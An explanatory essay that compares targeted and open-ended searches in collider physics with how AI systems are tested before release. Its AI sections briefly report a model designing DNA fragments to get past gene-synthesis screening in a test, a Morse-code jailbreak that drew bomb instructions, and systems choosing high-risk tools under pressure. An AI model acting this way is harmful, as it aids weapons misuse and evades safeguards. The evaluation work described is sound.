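# Named threats or open-ended search in AI evaluations: the comparison with particle physics

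## The two ways of searching, in colliders and in AI testing

Before a company releases a new AI system, testers have limited time to look for dangers. They can work through a prepared list of threats, such as the system helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network, or they can put the system into many different situations and watch for anything odd. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its priorities both better accounts of how attackers might use AI and fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release. Testers still have to decide how to divide their time between the two approaches.

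Physicists who analyze data from a particle collider face a similar choice. A targeted search looks for a signal that somebody has described in advance. Physicists call it model-dependent because the description comes from a model, meaning a theory. An open-ended search, which physicists call model-independent or model-agnostic, looks for any departure from what the searchers expect. In Scientific American's *LHC Physicists Embrace Brute-Force Approach to Particle Hunt* (2018), Davide Castelvecchi likened targeted search to looking for one particular word in a text, and open-ended search to spell-checking the whole text. Physicists have worked extensively on what each kind of search can establish, which makes the comparison appealing to people who test AI, but how well the analogy fits needs to be checked point by point.

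### What a collider experiment records

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energy. Bunches of particles meet up to 40 million times a second, according to CMS, one of the large experiments there. A heavy new particle would usually fall apart before it reached any instrument, so physicists have to infer it from the debris. CERN's *How a detector works* describes the layers that catch this debris. Tracking devices follow charged particles as a magnetic field bends their paths, and the curvature gives the momentum. Calorimeters stop most particles and measure the energy they lose. Other instruments measure velocity, which together with momentum gives the mass and hence the identity. The combined record of a collision shows which particles came out, in what directions and with what energies. The experiments cannot keep every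 record, so an automatic "trigger" selects some to save, based on what people decided would be interesting before any search began.

Physicists then sort the collisions, or "events", by what came out of them. *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) gives the example of a class of events with two muons (heavier relatives of the electron) and a jet (a narrow spray of particles). Another class might hold events with two photons. For each class, physicists want to know how many events to expect if nothing new is happening.

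Physicists calculate the expected number of events in each class using simulations based on the Standard Model, the theory of matter and forces developed in the early 1970s. The theory covers six quarks, six leptons (including the electron and the muon) and three of the four fundamental forces. CERN's *The Standard Model* credits it with explaining almost all experimental results. Torbet (2026), in *‘Very, very exciting!’*, gives its notable success as the Higgs boson, which experimenters found in 2012, almost half a century after theorists predicted it.

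But the Standard Model does not include gravity, has no particle that could be dark matter, and does not explain what happened to the antimatter after the big bang. Nobody knows what the missing physics would look like in a detector, so physicists search for event counts or energy distributions that the theory cannot account for. Torbet reports that one current candidate is an LHC measurement of how a particle called the B meson decays.

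### Background, signal and the sigma scale

The background is what physicists would observe if nothing new were present. The signal is what a new particle would add to it. The null hypothesis is that the data contain only background, and the alternative is that they contain background plus signal. A Higgs boson, for example, can decay into a pair of photons, but more common processes also produce photon pairs. According to Scientific American, physicists searching for the Higgs first simulated how many pairs to expect from these other processes, then counted all the pairs in the data and found a slight excess within a narrow range of energies.

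Whether an excess means anything depends on how easily chance could have produced it. Lyons (2012), in *Discovery or fluke*, has an example small enough to work through. An underground detector is waiting for particles of dark matter, and ordinary sources such as radioactive contamination should produce 3.1 events on average over the run. Events that arrive at random and independently follow the Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly n events from background alone is

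P(n) = e^(−3.1) × 3.1ⁿ / n!

The p-value of a result is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least that extreme. Here it is the sum of P(n) over the observed count and every higher count. Five events give a p-value of about 0.2, which would be unremarkable. Ten events give about 0.0014, and sixteen, the number in Lyons's example, give about 2 in 10 million.

Physicists usually restate such numbers in sigmas, the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Ten events in the example come to about 3 sigma and sixteen to about 5. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at 5 sigma, a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Lyons says the rule is so strict partly because many exciting signals at 3 or 4 sigma went away when more data arrived. Physicists still follow this convention. The University of Manchester's *Manchester physicists step closer to the ‘Zeptoverse’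 after 42-year particle search* (2026) is about a decay that should happen only once in around 10 billion beauty particles. The result stands at 3.2 sigma, which physicists count as evidence but not yet as a discovery.

A p-value is the probability of the data if there is only background, but it is easily misread as the probability that there is only background. The two can be very different, just as the probability that a woman is pregnant is low while the probability that a pregnant person is a woman is close to one. A p-value is also only as accurate as the estimate of the background. If the detector is more contaminated than the experimenters thought and the true background is 4.4 events, Lyons calculates that 16 events are a hundred times more likely to occur by chance, and the significance of the discovery falls to a little over 4 sigma.

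Both kinds of search rely on this arithmetic. In a targeted search, physicists work out beforehand where a particular signal would appear and how large it would be. If they see no excess, they can still publish an exclusion, a statement that they would probably have seen a signal above a given size. In an open-ended search, they compare many classes of events with the Standard Model, as ATLAS did with more than 700. They must then allow for the look-elsewhere effect, because the more places they search, the more likely they are to find something striking by chance alone. The ATLAS Collaboration calls its search "model-independent" with the qualification that it assumes no particular signal but still depends on the Standard Model's prediction.

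In 2018, most of the people and money at the LHC experiments still went to targeted searches. Arnd Meyer, a physicist on CMS, worried that while hundreds of his colleagues worked on the Higgs boson and supersymmetry, a favoured extension of the Standard Model, "maybe we are missing something nobody thought of". Tulika Bose, also of CMS, told Scientific American that some people doubted that general searches were useful when the targeted ones already covered so much.

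### How testers look for dangers in AI systems

A targeted search of an AI system begins with a threat model, which describes how the system's capability or behaviour could lead to a harm and who or what would cause it. Developers publish their threat models and test results in system cards, long reports released with a new system that describe its capabilities, its behaviour in tests and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one system, includes a threat model labelled CB-1, in which the system significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it. A second threat model, CB-2, concerns a new kind of weapon, and the system would do the work of one of the few world-leading specialists whom a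 well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that a threat model requires. Testing this directly could mean having volunteers build a weapon, so testers use safe, measurable substitutes called proxy tasks. They may ask the system questions about virology, or run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the system and others without it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that such measures are imperfect guides to the real risk, because someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry out an attack.

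For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long tasks in planning how to acquire a pathogen, and treated any score above 0.80 as notable. The system scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the system could do. Testers call this effort to bring out a system's full abilities "elicitation". Anthropic concluded that the system may well cross the CB-1 threshold, though it is hard to be fully confident, and that it falls short of CB-2. Like physicists, Anthropic described the signal before testing for it, but experts reached the verdict by weighing several scores together, without a p-value.

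Developers run many of these tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house but also brought in outsiders, including METR, a group of AI safety researchers who looked at whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Governments also have their own testers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the length of the cyber tasks leading systems can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Such results matter because developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first system to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each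 step. OpenAI tightened its controls even on internal use.

Anthropic's card also describes something closer to an open-ended search. In its "automated behavioural audit", another AI system acts as an auditor and probes the system under test in about 4,100 sessions. The auditor can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try a different line. Sessions start from a list of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and some scenarios are meant only to draw out behaviour that might be surprising. A separate AI judge then scores every session on several dozen dimensions, including unlikely ones, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda.

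Like some collider searches, the audit looks even where nobody expects to find anything. But it is only partly open-ended, because people chose the scenarios and the dimensions. It also has no equivalent of the Standard Model, whose predictions physicists at CERN compare with their data. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing systems with one another, so earlier systems serve as the baseline, and nobody has shown that those systems were sound.

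| | Collider experiment | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted search | Work out what a stated new particle would add to certain events, then compare the count there with the background | State a path to a harm, then test whether the system can or would take a step along it |
| Open-ended search | Compare many classes of events with the Standard Model and follow up the largest departures | Put the system through many varied situations and follow up behaviour that nobody expected |

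### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The CB-1 tests and the behavioural audit also differ in a way that has no obvious counterpart in physics. The tests concern capability, while the audit mostly concerns propensity, the field's usual term for what a system tends to do when it has several options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of capability from philosophy and says that a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A system can therefore have a capability it tends not to use, as a locksmith can be able to open his neighbours' front door but never do so.

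Risk depends on both a system's capabilities and its tendencies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 agenda, treats capabilities as the source of a hazard and says testers need to know a system's tendencies to judge how likely the harm is. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says dangerous-capability evaluations give an upper bound on the potential risk. That holds only if elicitation has brought out everything the system can do, and the 2025 agenda said tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

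*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers analyse their systems mainly through capability assessments, which show what a system can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced tests for four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. It found that differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance, even between systems with similar capabilities.

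*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies, and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as one reason to measure them. Each test item has a lower and an upper limit on the scale of a tendency, and a system that falls between them should do well on that item. A system can fail some items by being too cautious and others by not being cautious enough. Researchers use prompts to push a system to different points on a scale from −3 to +3, score its answers, and estimate by maximum likelihood where it sits on the scale.

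All of this is targeted search, since somebody named the tendency and defined a scale for it before the test began. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) is also targeted search, testing whether AI systems under pressure choose high-risk tools. The systems frequently did, even though they lacked the capability to carry out such actions unaided, so a system can have a dangerous tendency without the matching capability.

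The two distinctions therefore do not match exactly, although in practice testers mostly use targeted search to test for capabilities, and use open-ended search mainly for tendencies. This is probably because a capability shows only when a tester thinks of a task that calls for it, while a tendency can show during any task, when the system does something that nobody asked for. OpenAI used this when it ran Astra through a simulation with more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and counted the flags for misaligned behaviour.

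Some cases involve both a capability and a tendency. The 2025 Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release. The capability was reading Morse code and the tendency was answering the request. A tester who thought of the combination could have checked for it in five minutes. When capability tests miss bad behaviour, that shows testers should also examine tendencies, but it doesn't show that they need open-ended search, because a targeted test of the right tendency might have caught the same behaviour. The case for open-ended search has to rest on behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for.

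## How a particle search for a named signal ends in an exclusion

A targeted search that finds nothing can still rule out part of a theory. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for direct pair production of top squarks*, looked for a hypothetical particle called the top squark, saw no sign of it, and excluded masses up to 1060 GeV. (Physicists state masses as energies, and a proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV.) To set that limit, ATLAS needed a detailed description of the particle and an estimate of how often the detector would have detected it, in addition to the collision data.

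### Describing the signal and choosing the events

Supersymmetry, the theory behind the search, gives every known particle a partner. The top squark is the partner of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Theorists have hoped that the top squark is fairly light, because it would then cancel large quantum corrections to the mass of the Higgs boson. The full theory has too many unknown numbers to test at once, so ATLAS assumed that collisions would produce top squarks in pairs and that each would always decay into a top quark and a neutralino, a stable particle that would escape the detector and might account for dark matter. That left two unknowns, the masses of the top squark and the neutralino.

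The physicists then simulated the signal, both the collisions and the detector's response, for many combinations of the two masses. The top squark ranged from 500 to 1300 GeV and the neutralino up to 800 GeV, in steps of 100 GeV. The signal events they wanted would contain two electrons or muons with opposite charges, at least two jets, including one or more from a bottom quark, and missing transverse momentum. The colliding protons have almost no sideways momentum, so the sideways momenta of the detected debris should cancel out. If they don't, something invisible has probably carried momentum away.

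Ordinary pairs of top quarks leave similar debris, with neutrinos as the invisible particles. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) explains that the ideal way to separate the two is to divide the probability of seeing each event from the signal by the probability of seeing it from the background, and keep the events with the highest ratios. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule catches more of the signal for the same rate of false alarms. Nobody can calculate these ratios exactly for real collisions, so ATLAS trained six neural networks on simulated events and kept the events that scored highest. The best rule depends on the signal. The size of the gap between the two masses changes what the debris looks like, so ATLAS used different networks for small, medium and large gaps.

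ATLAS also needed to estimate how many background events would pass the selection. Simulations can be off by 10% or more, so the physicists corrected them using control regions, which are sets of real events that resemble the selected ones but should contain almost no signal. For ordinary top-quark pairs, the corrections ranged from a factor of 0.86 to 1.11. The physicists then checked the corrected predictions on further sets of events that were closer to the selected ones. One of these sets had an excess of more than 2 sigma, but ATLAS found nothing unusual in its events.

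Physicists try to settle all of this before they look at the events that matter. Lyons reports that many experiments use "blind" analyses so that physicists' hopes for a result cannot subconsciously influence which data they keep. According to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI methods in physics, they should also decide in advance what kind of limit to report. If they publish an upper limit when they see no excess but something else when they do, a practice called flip-flopping, their stated confidence levels will be wrong.

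ATLAS then counted the high-scoring events and published totals for twelve sets of them. In one set it expected 10.3 background events and found 10. The largest discrepancy was in a set where it expected 13.2 and found 21. That has a p-value of 0.04, which is unremarkable across twelve sets. An excess of 5 sigma would have allowed ATLAS to claim a discovery. It found no such excess, so the physicists could ask which top squarks would have produced more events than they saw.

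### From a count to a limit

The number of signal events to expect in the final count is

N = σ × L × ε

The cross-section, σ, measures how readily collisions produce the signal. Physicists express it as an area, usually in femtobarns (1 fb is 10⁻⁴³ square metres). The integrated luminosity, L, measures how much collision data the experiment has collected, in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹). A process with a cross-section of 1 fb happens once per inverse femtobarn on average, so it would have happened about 140 times in the 140 fb⁻¹ that ATLAS collected between 2015 and 2018. The efficiency, ε, is the share of signal events that the detector would register and the selection would keep.

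The simplest limit comes from an experiment that expects no background and counts zero events. If the signal would produce s events on average, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing none as e^(−s). The larger s is, the harder it is to explain an empty result. By convention, physicists exclude a signal at 95% confidence if it had at most a 5% chance of producing so few events. The limit is therefore where

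e^(−s) = 0.05, so s = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

The experiment excludes any signal that should have produced more than about three events. (The same arithmetic applies to a batch of independent AI tests in which nothing goes wrong.) Now suppose the experiment collected 100 fb⁻¹ and had an efficiency of 20%. The largest cross-section that survives is

σ = 3.0 / (100 × 0.20) = 0.15 fb

Physicists use the theory to turn the limit on cross-section into a limit on mass. Heavier particles are harder to produce, so the predicted cross-section falls as the mass rises. At some mass it drops below the limit, and the experiment excludes the lighter masses it tested. When two masses are unknown, the result is a region on a chart. ATLAS's figure of 1060 GeV holds only if the neutralino has no mass, and a top squark of 900 GeV is not excluded if the neutralino is heavier than 560 GeV. The limits are much weaker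 when the gap between the two masses is smaller than the mass of a top quark. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) excludes such top squarks only up to 500–540 GeV.

None of this works for a signal that nobody has described, because physicists get the efficiency by simulating the signal. In the worked example, the empty count shows only that the cross-section times the efficiency (σ × ε) is below 0.03 fb. The limit on the cross-section is therefore 0.15 fb if the efficiency is 20%, and 3 fb if it is 1%. If the efficiency is zero, there is no limit.

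ATLAS's top-squark paper, for example, gives "model-independent" limits as well as limits on top squarks. For the set with 10 events, the data allow at most 7.7 signal events in 140 fb⁻¹, or about 0.05 fb. But this limit applies to the "visible" cross-section, which is the cross-section multiplied by the unknown efficiency. Collisions could be producing some undescribed particle at a thousand times that rate without ATLAS noticing, if fewer than one in a thousand of those events passed the selection.

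### When a low count is only luck

A real experiment usually has some background, and a chance shortfall in it can produce an absurd limit. Suppose the underground dark matter detector, with 3.1 expected background events, records none. The 5% rule excludes every s for which e^−(s + 3.1) is below 0.05. Background alone leaves the detector empty about 4.5% of the time, so even s = 0 is excluded, and with it every possible signal, including those far too weak for the detector to pick up. Cowan points out that under this rule physicists would exclude one in every twenty theories that their experiment could not test.

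The usual remedy is the CLs method, which the physicist Alex Read proposed. Instead of the bare p-value, physicists use a ratio:

CLs = P(a count this low or lower, with signal and background) / P(a count this low or lower, with background alone)

They exclude the signal only if the ratio is 0.05 or less. For the empty detector, the ratio is e^−(s + 3.1) divided by e^−3.1, which is e^−s, so the limit goes back to 3.0 events. If a signal would hardly change the count, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the ratio is close to one and the signal is not excluded. When the experiment is highly sensitive to the signal, a count low enough to exclude it is usually normal for background alone, so the denominator is not far from one and CLs gives almost the same answer as the ordinary p-value.

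Physicists exclude less with CLs than with the ordinary rule, which *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) describes as a trade-off for the protection CLs gives. ATLAS at one time used a rival method that kept the ordinary p-value but capped how strong a limit could get from a chance shortfall. Two experiments at the Tevatron, an American collider, compared the methods in *Combined CDF and D0 Upper Limits on Standard Model Higgs Boson Production* (2011). The rival method would have enlarged the range of Higgs masses they expected to exclude by about 40%, but it had a higher rate of false exclusions, and its results depended on where the cap was set, which was arbitrary. ATLAS used CLs for its 2026 limits on the top squark.

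### The Higgs boson at LEP

One of the best-known exclusions came from LEP, a collider at CERN that smashed electrons into positrons until 2000. The Standard Model did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson, but for any given mass it predicted how often collisions would produce one and how it would decay, so physicists could test one mass after another. *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* (2003) combined data from the four LEP experiments. In the part of the data where a Higgs boson of 115 GeV would have stood out best, physicists expected 15.8 events from background alone and 24.2 if the particle existed. They found 17. The search excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence.

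The CLs method changed the result for one of the four experiments, DELPHI. Its data fit a Higgs boson of 115 GeV poorly, with a p-value of 0.03, so under the ordinary rule DELPHI could have excluded that mass on its own. But background alone would have given a result at least that unfavourable to the Higgs boson 21% of the time. The CLs value is the ratio of the two, 0.03 / 0.21, or about 0.14, which is too high for an exclusion.

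Physicists also calculate an expected limit, which describes how good a search is without depending on luck. They can do this before they look at the data. They simulate the experiment many times with background only, calculate the limit each time, and take the median. They usually also give the ranges that contain the middle 68% and 95% of the simulated limits. If the observed limit is much stronger than the expected one, there were probably fewer background events than expected. If it is much weaker, the data contain an excess of events, which could be chance or a signal.

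For the LEP experiments together, the expected limit was 115.3 GeV, but a slight excess of events at high masses lowered the observed limit to 114.4 GeV. Individual experiments differed more. DELPHI and ALEPH had similar expected limits, 113.3 and 113.5 GeV, but their observed limits were 114.3 and 111.5 GeV. Almost all of the difference between the observed limits came from the events each experiment happened to record, rather than from the sensitivity of the instruments.

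Physicists also use expected limits to avoid picking whichever result looks best. ATLAS had three versions of its top-squark selection, and for each combination of masses it used the one with the best expected limit, regardless of the observed data. The observed limits were slightly weaker than expected because of small excesses in the 2015–2018 data.

"Excluded" is a strong word for what these searches establish, because the 5% threshold for an exclusion is far laxer than the 5-sigma threshold for a discovery. Lyons suggests that "disfavored" might be a better term. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) say in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that if the LHC had found a significant Higgs signal in the excluded range below 114.4 GeV, most physicists would still have wanted to call it a discovery. The Higgs boson was later found at about 125 GeV, above that range.

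### Making one limit serve many theories

The LEP physicists had a theory that fixed everything except one number. Supersymmetry is much less definite, which leads to the main objection to targeted searches. King (2024), in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, notes that physicists who search for the precise signal of a detailed theory may learn almost nothing about a slightly different theory. Supersymmetry has too many variants for physicists to search for each one separately.

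Physicists address this with simplified models, which describe a few new particles instead of a whole theory. A model specifies the particles' masses, how often collisions produce them and how they decay. ATLAS's top-squark search used one with two new particles and one kind of decay. *Simplified Models for LHC New Physics Searches* (Alves, Arkani-Hamed and colleagues, 2011) lists dozens of these models and explains how to apply a limit to another theory. For each process in the new theory that produces the same pattern of particles, physicists multiply the cross-section by the fraction of decays that follow the pattern and by the efficiency for that pattern. They add up the results and multiply by the luminosity to get the expected number of signal events, then compare it with the largest number that the data allow.

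Suppose that in another theory only half of top squarks decay into a top quark and a neutralino. Both members of a pair would then do so only a quarter of the time, so the theory predicts a quarter as many events of the kind ATLAS looked for, and the mass limit is lower. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that simplified models are "clearly not model-independent". They also warn that this procedure gives weaker limits than a direct study of the other theory would, because it ignores any decays that the simplified model leaves out.

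Outsiders can only do this if they know the efficiencies. In a search for extra dimensions of space, ATLAS published the share of simulated signal events that survived each step of the selection. According to *Projected sensitivity to the ADD large extra dimensions model* (2026), ATLAS published these figures for one choice of the theory's parameters. Anyone interested in a different choice has to run their own simulation or assume that the efficiency is similar.

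The range of masses a search can exclude depends on the theory being tested, and a different decay can lower the limit considerably. ATLAS combined two searches to exclude top squarks up to 1230 GeV, assuming they always decay into top quarks (Greco, 2026, *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*). A search that assumed they were equally likely to decay into top quarks or the lighter charm quarks excluded them only up to 800 GeV.

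Searches for supersymmetry often rely on missing momentum, so they can lose sensitivity if the neutralino is unstable. If it decays into jets inside the detector, much of that momentum is no longer missing. ATLAS reused thirteen of its searches on six theories of this kind in *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (2026). In one case, the sensitivity fell rapidly as the neutralino's lifetime got shorter. *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026), from CMS, does not require missing momentum. It excludes gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, up to masses of 1890 GeV for one such decay. A second targeted search can therefore cover a theory that the first one missed, but only after somebody has thought of that theory.

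A simplified model can also make a limit too weak. The usual one for squarks, the partners of quarks, treats gluinos as too heavy to matter. Agashe, Franceschini and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model*, argue that no realistic version of the theory allows this. A very heavy gluino would raise the squarks' masses through quantum corrections, so it cannot be more than about two or three times as heavy as they are. At that mass it would still help to produce squarks. They calculate that the LHC would produce more than 60 times as many squarks as the simplified model predicts if squarks had a mass of 3 TeV (3000 GeV) and gluinos were twice as heavy.

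Agashe and colleagues recalculated the squark mass limit from an existing ATLAS search with the gluino included. The limit rose from the usual 1.7–1.8 TeV to between 2.6 and 3.0 TeV with no new collision data. The data allowed the same number of events as before, but the theory now predicted many more. They recommend adding the ratio of the gluino and squark masses to the simplified model as a third unknown. Their own limit also depends on a choice of theory. In a less common form of supersymmetry, with a different type of gluino, collisions would produce fewer squarks and the same data would exclude less.

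## How physicists search without naming a signal

Theorists can describe more signals than experimenters can test, and physicists on D0, an experiment at the Tevatron, faced this problem in the 1990s. The D0 Collaboration (2000), in *Search for New Physics in e mu X Data at D0*, counted three broad kinds of theory about how the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, get their mass. These included hundreds of specific theories, at most one of which could be right, and testing each new one took almost as much work as testing the last. Choudalakis (2008), in *Model Independent Search For New Physics At The Tevatron*, objected to picking one theory "arbitrarily" when nobody knew how likely any of them was.

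The argument has become stronger since the LHC started up, because physicists there have found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson, despite thousands of targeted searches. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021), in *The LHC Olympics 2020*, suspect that the reliance on named theories has left "blind spots", and Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, asks whether physicists have "even thought of the right one". According to *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in LHC Collider Searches* (2025), the lack of discoveries has helped to make open-ended methods a mainstream topic at ATLAS. It is a reason to look more widely but not to expect success, because there may be no new particles within the LHC's reach for any search to find.

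### Sleuth, H1 and the CDF global search

D0's method, Sleuth, had four steps. The physicists first sorted events into classes by the particles that came out of the collision. They then chose which quantities to examine in each class, using rules written before they looked at the data. These quantities were mostly sums of transverse momentum, the momentum perpendicular to the beam, because the decay products of a heavy new particle should have a lot of it. In each class, an algorithm found the region where background was least likely to have produced as many events as were observed. Finally, the physicists simulated the experiment many times with background only and counted how often chance produced a more striking excess.

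Fixing the rules in advance also let physicists judge unusual events fairly. CDF, the Tevatron's other large experiment, had recorded two unusual events containing an electron and a muon. Physicists tried to work out how likely the Standard Model was to produce "such a result", but they had to decide what counted as one after seeing the events.

Physicists cannot test an open-ended search on an unknown signal, so D0 tested Sleuth on known signals, treating them as unknown. The physicists left pairs of top quarks and pairs of W bosons out of the background prediction, and Sleuth was able to find them in real data. Abbott, Abdesselam and colleagues then applied the method to more than thirty classes of events, with the full background included, in *A Quasi-Model-Independent Search for New Physics at Large Transverse Momentum*. They found no sign of new physics. In 89% of simulated runs, chance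 alone produced something more striking than anything in the data.

H1, an experiment at the HERA collider in Hamburg, ran a similar search of collisions between electrons and protons. It covered all combinations of electrons, muons, photons, jets and missing momentum above 20 GeV. Schleper (2007) reports in *Searches for Physics beyond the Standard Model from HERA* that the largest deviation in 88 distributions had about a 2% probability of arising by chance, which is unremarkable after 88 tries. The deviation was in events with a muon, a jet and missing momentum, and it did not appear in data from ZEUS, HERA's other large experiment.

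Schleper concedes that an open-ended search may find no deviation even when the data contain new physics. Physicists who have not named a signal cannot remove much of the background without favouring some signals over others, so a real signal may be lost among the events that remain.

The CDF Collaboration ran a much larger search, reported in *Global Search for New Physics with 2.0/fb at CDF* (2008). It sorted more than 4 million events into 399 classes and examined them in three ways. Vista compared the number of events in each class, and the shapes of 19,650 distributions, with predictions. A "Bump Hunter" scanned 5,036 mass distributions for narrow peaks, since the debris of a new particle should add up to the same mass each time. Sleuth looked for excesses at high transverse momentum. In earlier tests, Sleuth had been about as sensitive as targeted searches to signals that fit its assumptions.

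The event counts agreed with the Standard Model, but 555 of the distributions differed from its predictions in shape by more than 3 sigma, even after CDF allowed for how many it had examined. CDF blamed most of these differences on a poor simulation of the low-energy radiation that accompanies jets. The Bump Hunter also found one significant peak, in the combined mass of four jets. Its significance was 4.1 sigma after a similar allowance, above the 3 sigma at which CDF would consider new physics. CDF attributed the peak to the same flaw in the simulation.

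That was probably right, since the flaw also appeared in events with three jets. Still, CDF dismissed the peak on its physicists' judgement. It had also adjusted its simulation with 43 correction factors fitted to the collision data. *General Searches for New Physics* (2008) describes how CDF kept feeding what it learned back into the simulation until it had either a clear case for new physics or a known source for every discrepancy. This process could hide a real signal by adjusting the simulation to match it. CDF tried to guard against over-tuning by keeping the corrections simple and using outside information to constrain 26 of them.

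Chance alone had an 8% probability of producing an excess as striking as the largest one Sleuth found anywhere in the CDF data, far above the 0.1% threshold for CDF to pursue it. But the four classes of events with the most striking excesses all contained an electron and a muon with the same electric charge. CDF called this intriguing, but couldn't easily estimate how unlikely the pattern was because it had noticed it only after the search.

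### The ATLAS general search

In its general search, ATLAS treated a deviation as a lead to follow up and required new data to claim a discovery. The first stage used collisions from 2015, with an integrated luminosity of 3.2 fb⁻¹. The physicists found 704 classes of events and kept the 686 in which they expected enough background to make a comparison. For each class they plotted the invariant mass, which is the combined mass of all the visible objects in the event, and the effective mass, which is the sum of those objects' transverse momenta plus any missing transverse momentum.

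An algorithm adapted from H1's then scanned each plot. It treated any run of neighbouring bins as a region, so it could detect both narrow peaks and broad excesses. A plot with n bins has n(n + 1)/2 such regions, so ten bins give 55, and there were 518,320 regions in total. The algorithm calculated a p-value for each usable region, counting shortfalls as well as excesses, and kept the smallest p-value in each class. For example, in events with a photon, three jets and missing momentum, ATLAS expected about 2.2 events with an invariant mass between 670 and 732 GeV and found 9. That was the largest deviation in the invariant-mass scan, with a p-value of 0.003.

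To allow for the look-elsewhere effect, ATLAS simulated the entire search many times with background only. In about 15% of these simulations, at least one class had a p-value below 1 in 10,000. ATLAS set the threshold for a follow-up so that background alone would reach it 5% of the time. It also set separate thresholds for the second and third smallest p-values, so that two or three modest excesses together could trigger a follow-up.

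In the second stage, physicists take each deviation that crosses the threshold and fix its class and range of values as a "signal region" to test. They first re-examine the deviation in the original data with a better estimate of the background, which should expose most errors in the simulation. If it remains, they run a blind analysis on a new data set of similar or larger size. Because they now test one or a few regions instead of half a million, they need little correction for the number of places searched. The search is now effectively a targeted one, with a signal that came from the data instead of from a theory.

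More than half of the background-only simulations had deviations at least as large as those in the 2015 data, so ATLAS had no significant deviation to follow up and never began the second stage. The same data contained a well-known excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, with a local significance of 3.9 sigma in a dedicated ATLAS search. The excess was less significant in the general search, which selected events and estimated the background differently, and it did not reappear in the 2016 data.

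Like D0 before it, ATLAS removed known processes from the prediction to check that the method could detect them. When the physicists left out collisions that produce a W and a Z boson, the scan of the real data flagged three classes. The events in all three classes contained three electrons or muons, a typical result of such collisions.

ATLAS also estimated how much sensitivity it lost by not naming a signal. In an open-ended search with about 10 fb⁻¹ of data divided between the two stages, it could expect to discover gluinos up to about 1.1 TeV. A dedicated search with the same amount of data could reach 1.35 TeV. The comparison is rough because the two figures assume different gluino decays and the second is not corrected for the number of places searched.

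CMS ran a similar search, *MUSiC* (2020), on eleven times as much data, 35.9 fb⁻¹ from 2016. It examined 498 classes and more than a thousand broader, overlapping ones, and found no significant deviation. CMS also tested the algorithm on simulated data containing a hypothetical heavier version of the W boson. The algorithm flagged the particle at masses of 2, 3 and 4 TeV but missed it at 5 TeV. A targeted search of the same real data excluded the particle up to 5.2 TeV, although an exclusion requires less evidence than a discovery.

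General searches also have gaps that more data would not fill. ATLAS dropped eight classes with one electron and some jets because jets are often mistaken for electrons and the simulation models this poorly. CMS considered only events with at least one electron or muon. Neither search treated the tau, the heaviest relative of the electron, as a separate kind of particle. Both searches could also miss a signal spread thinly over many events, with no local excess in any of the chosen plots.

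### Learning what ordinary events look like

A general search reduces each event to a few numbers, but a single jet can contain a hundred particles. Machine learning lets physicists use much more of this detail. One common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the description of an event into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Physicists train it on data that are almost entirely background. It becomes good at rebuilding ordinary events and usually does worse on kinds of event it has rarely encountered. The reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score, and in its simplest form is

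A = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the xᵢ are the measured numbers and the x̂ᵢ are the rebuilt ones.

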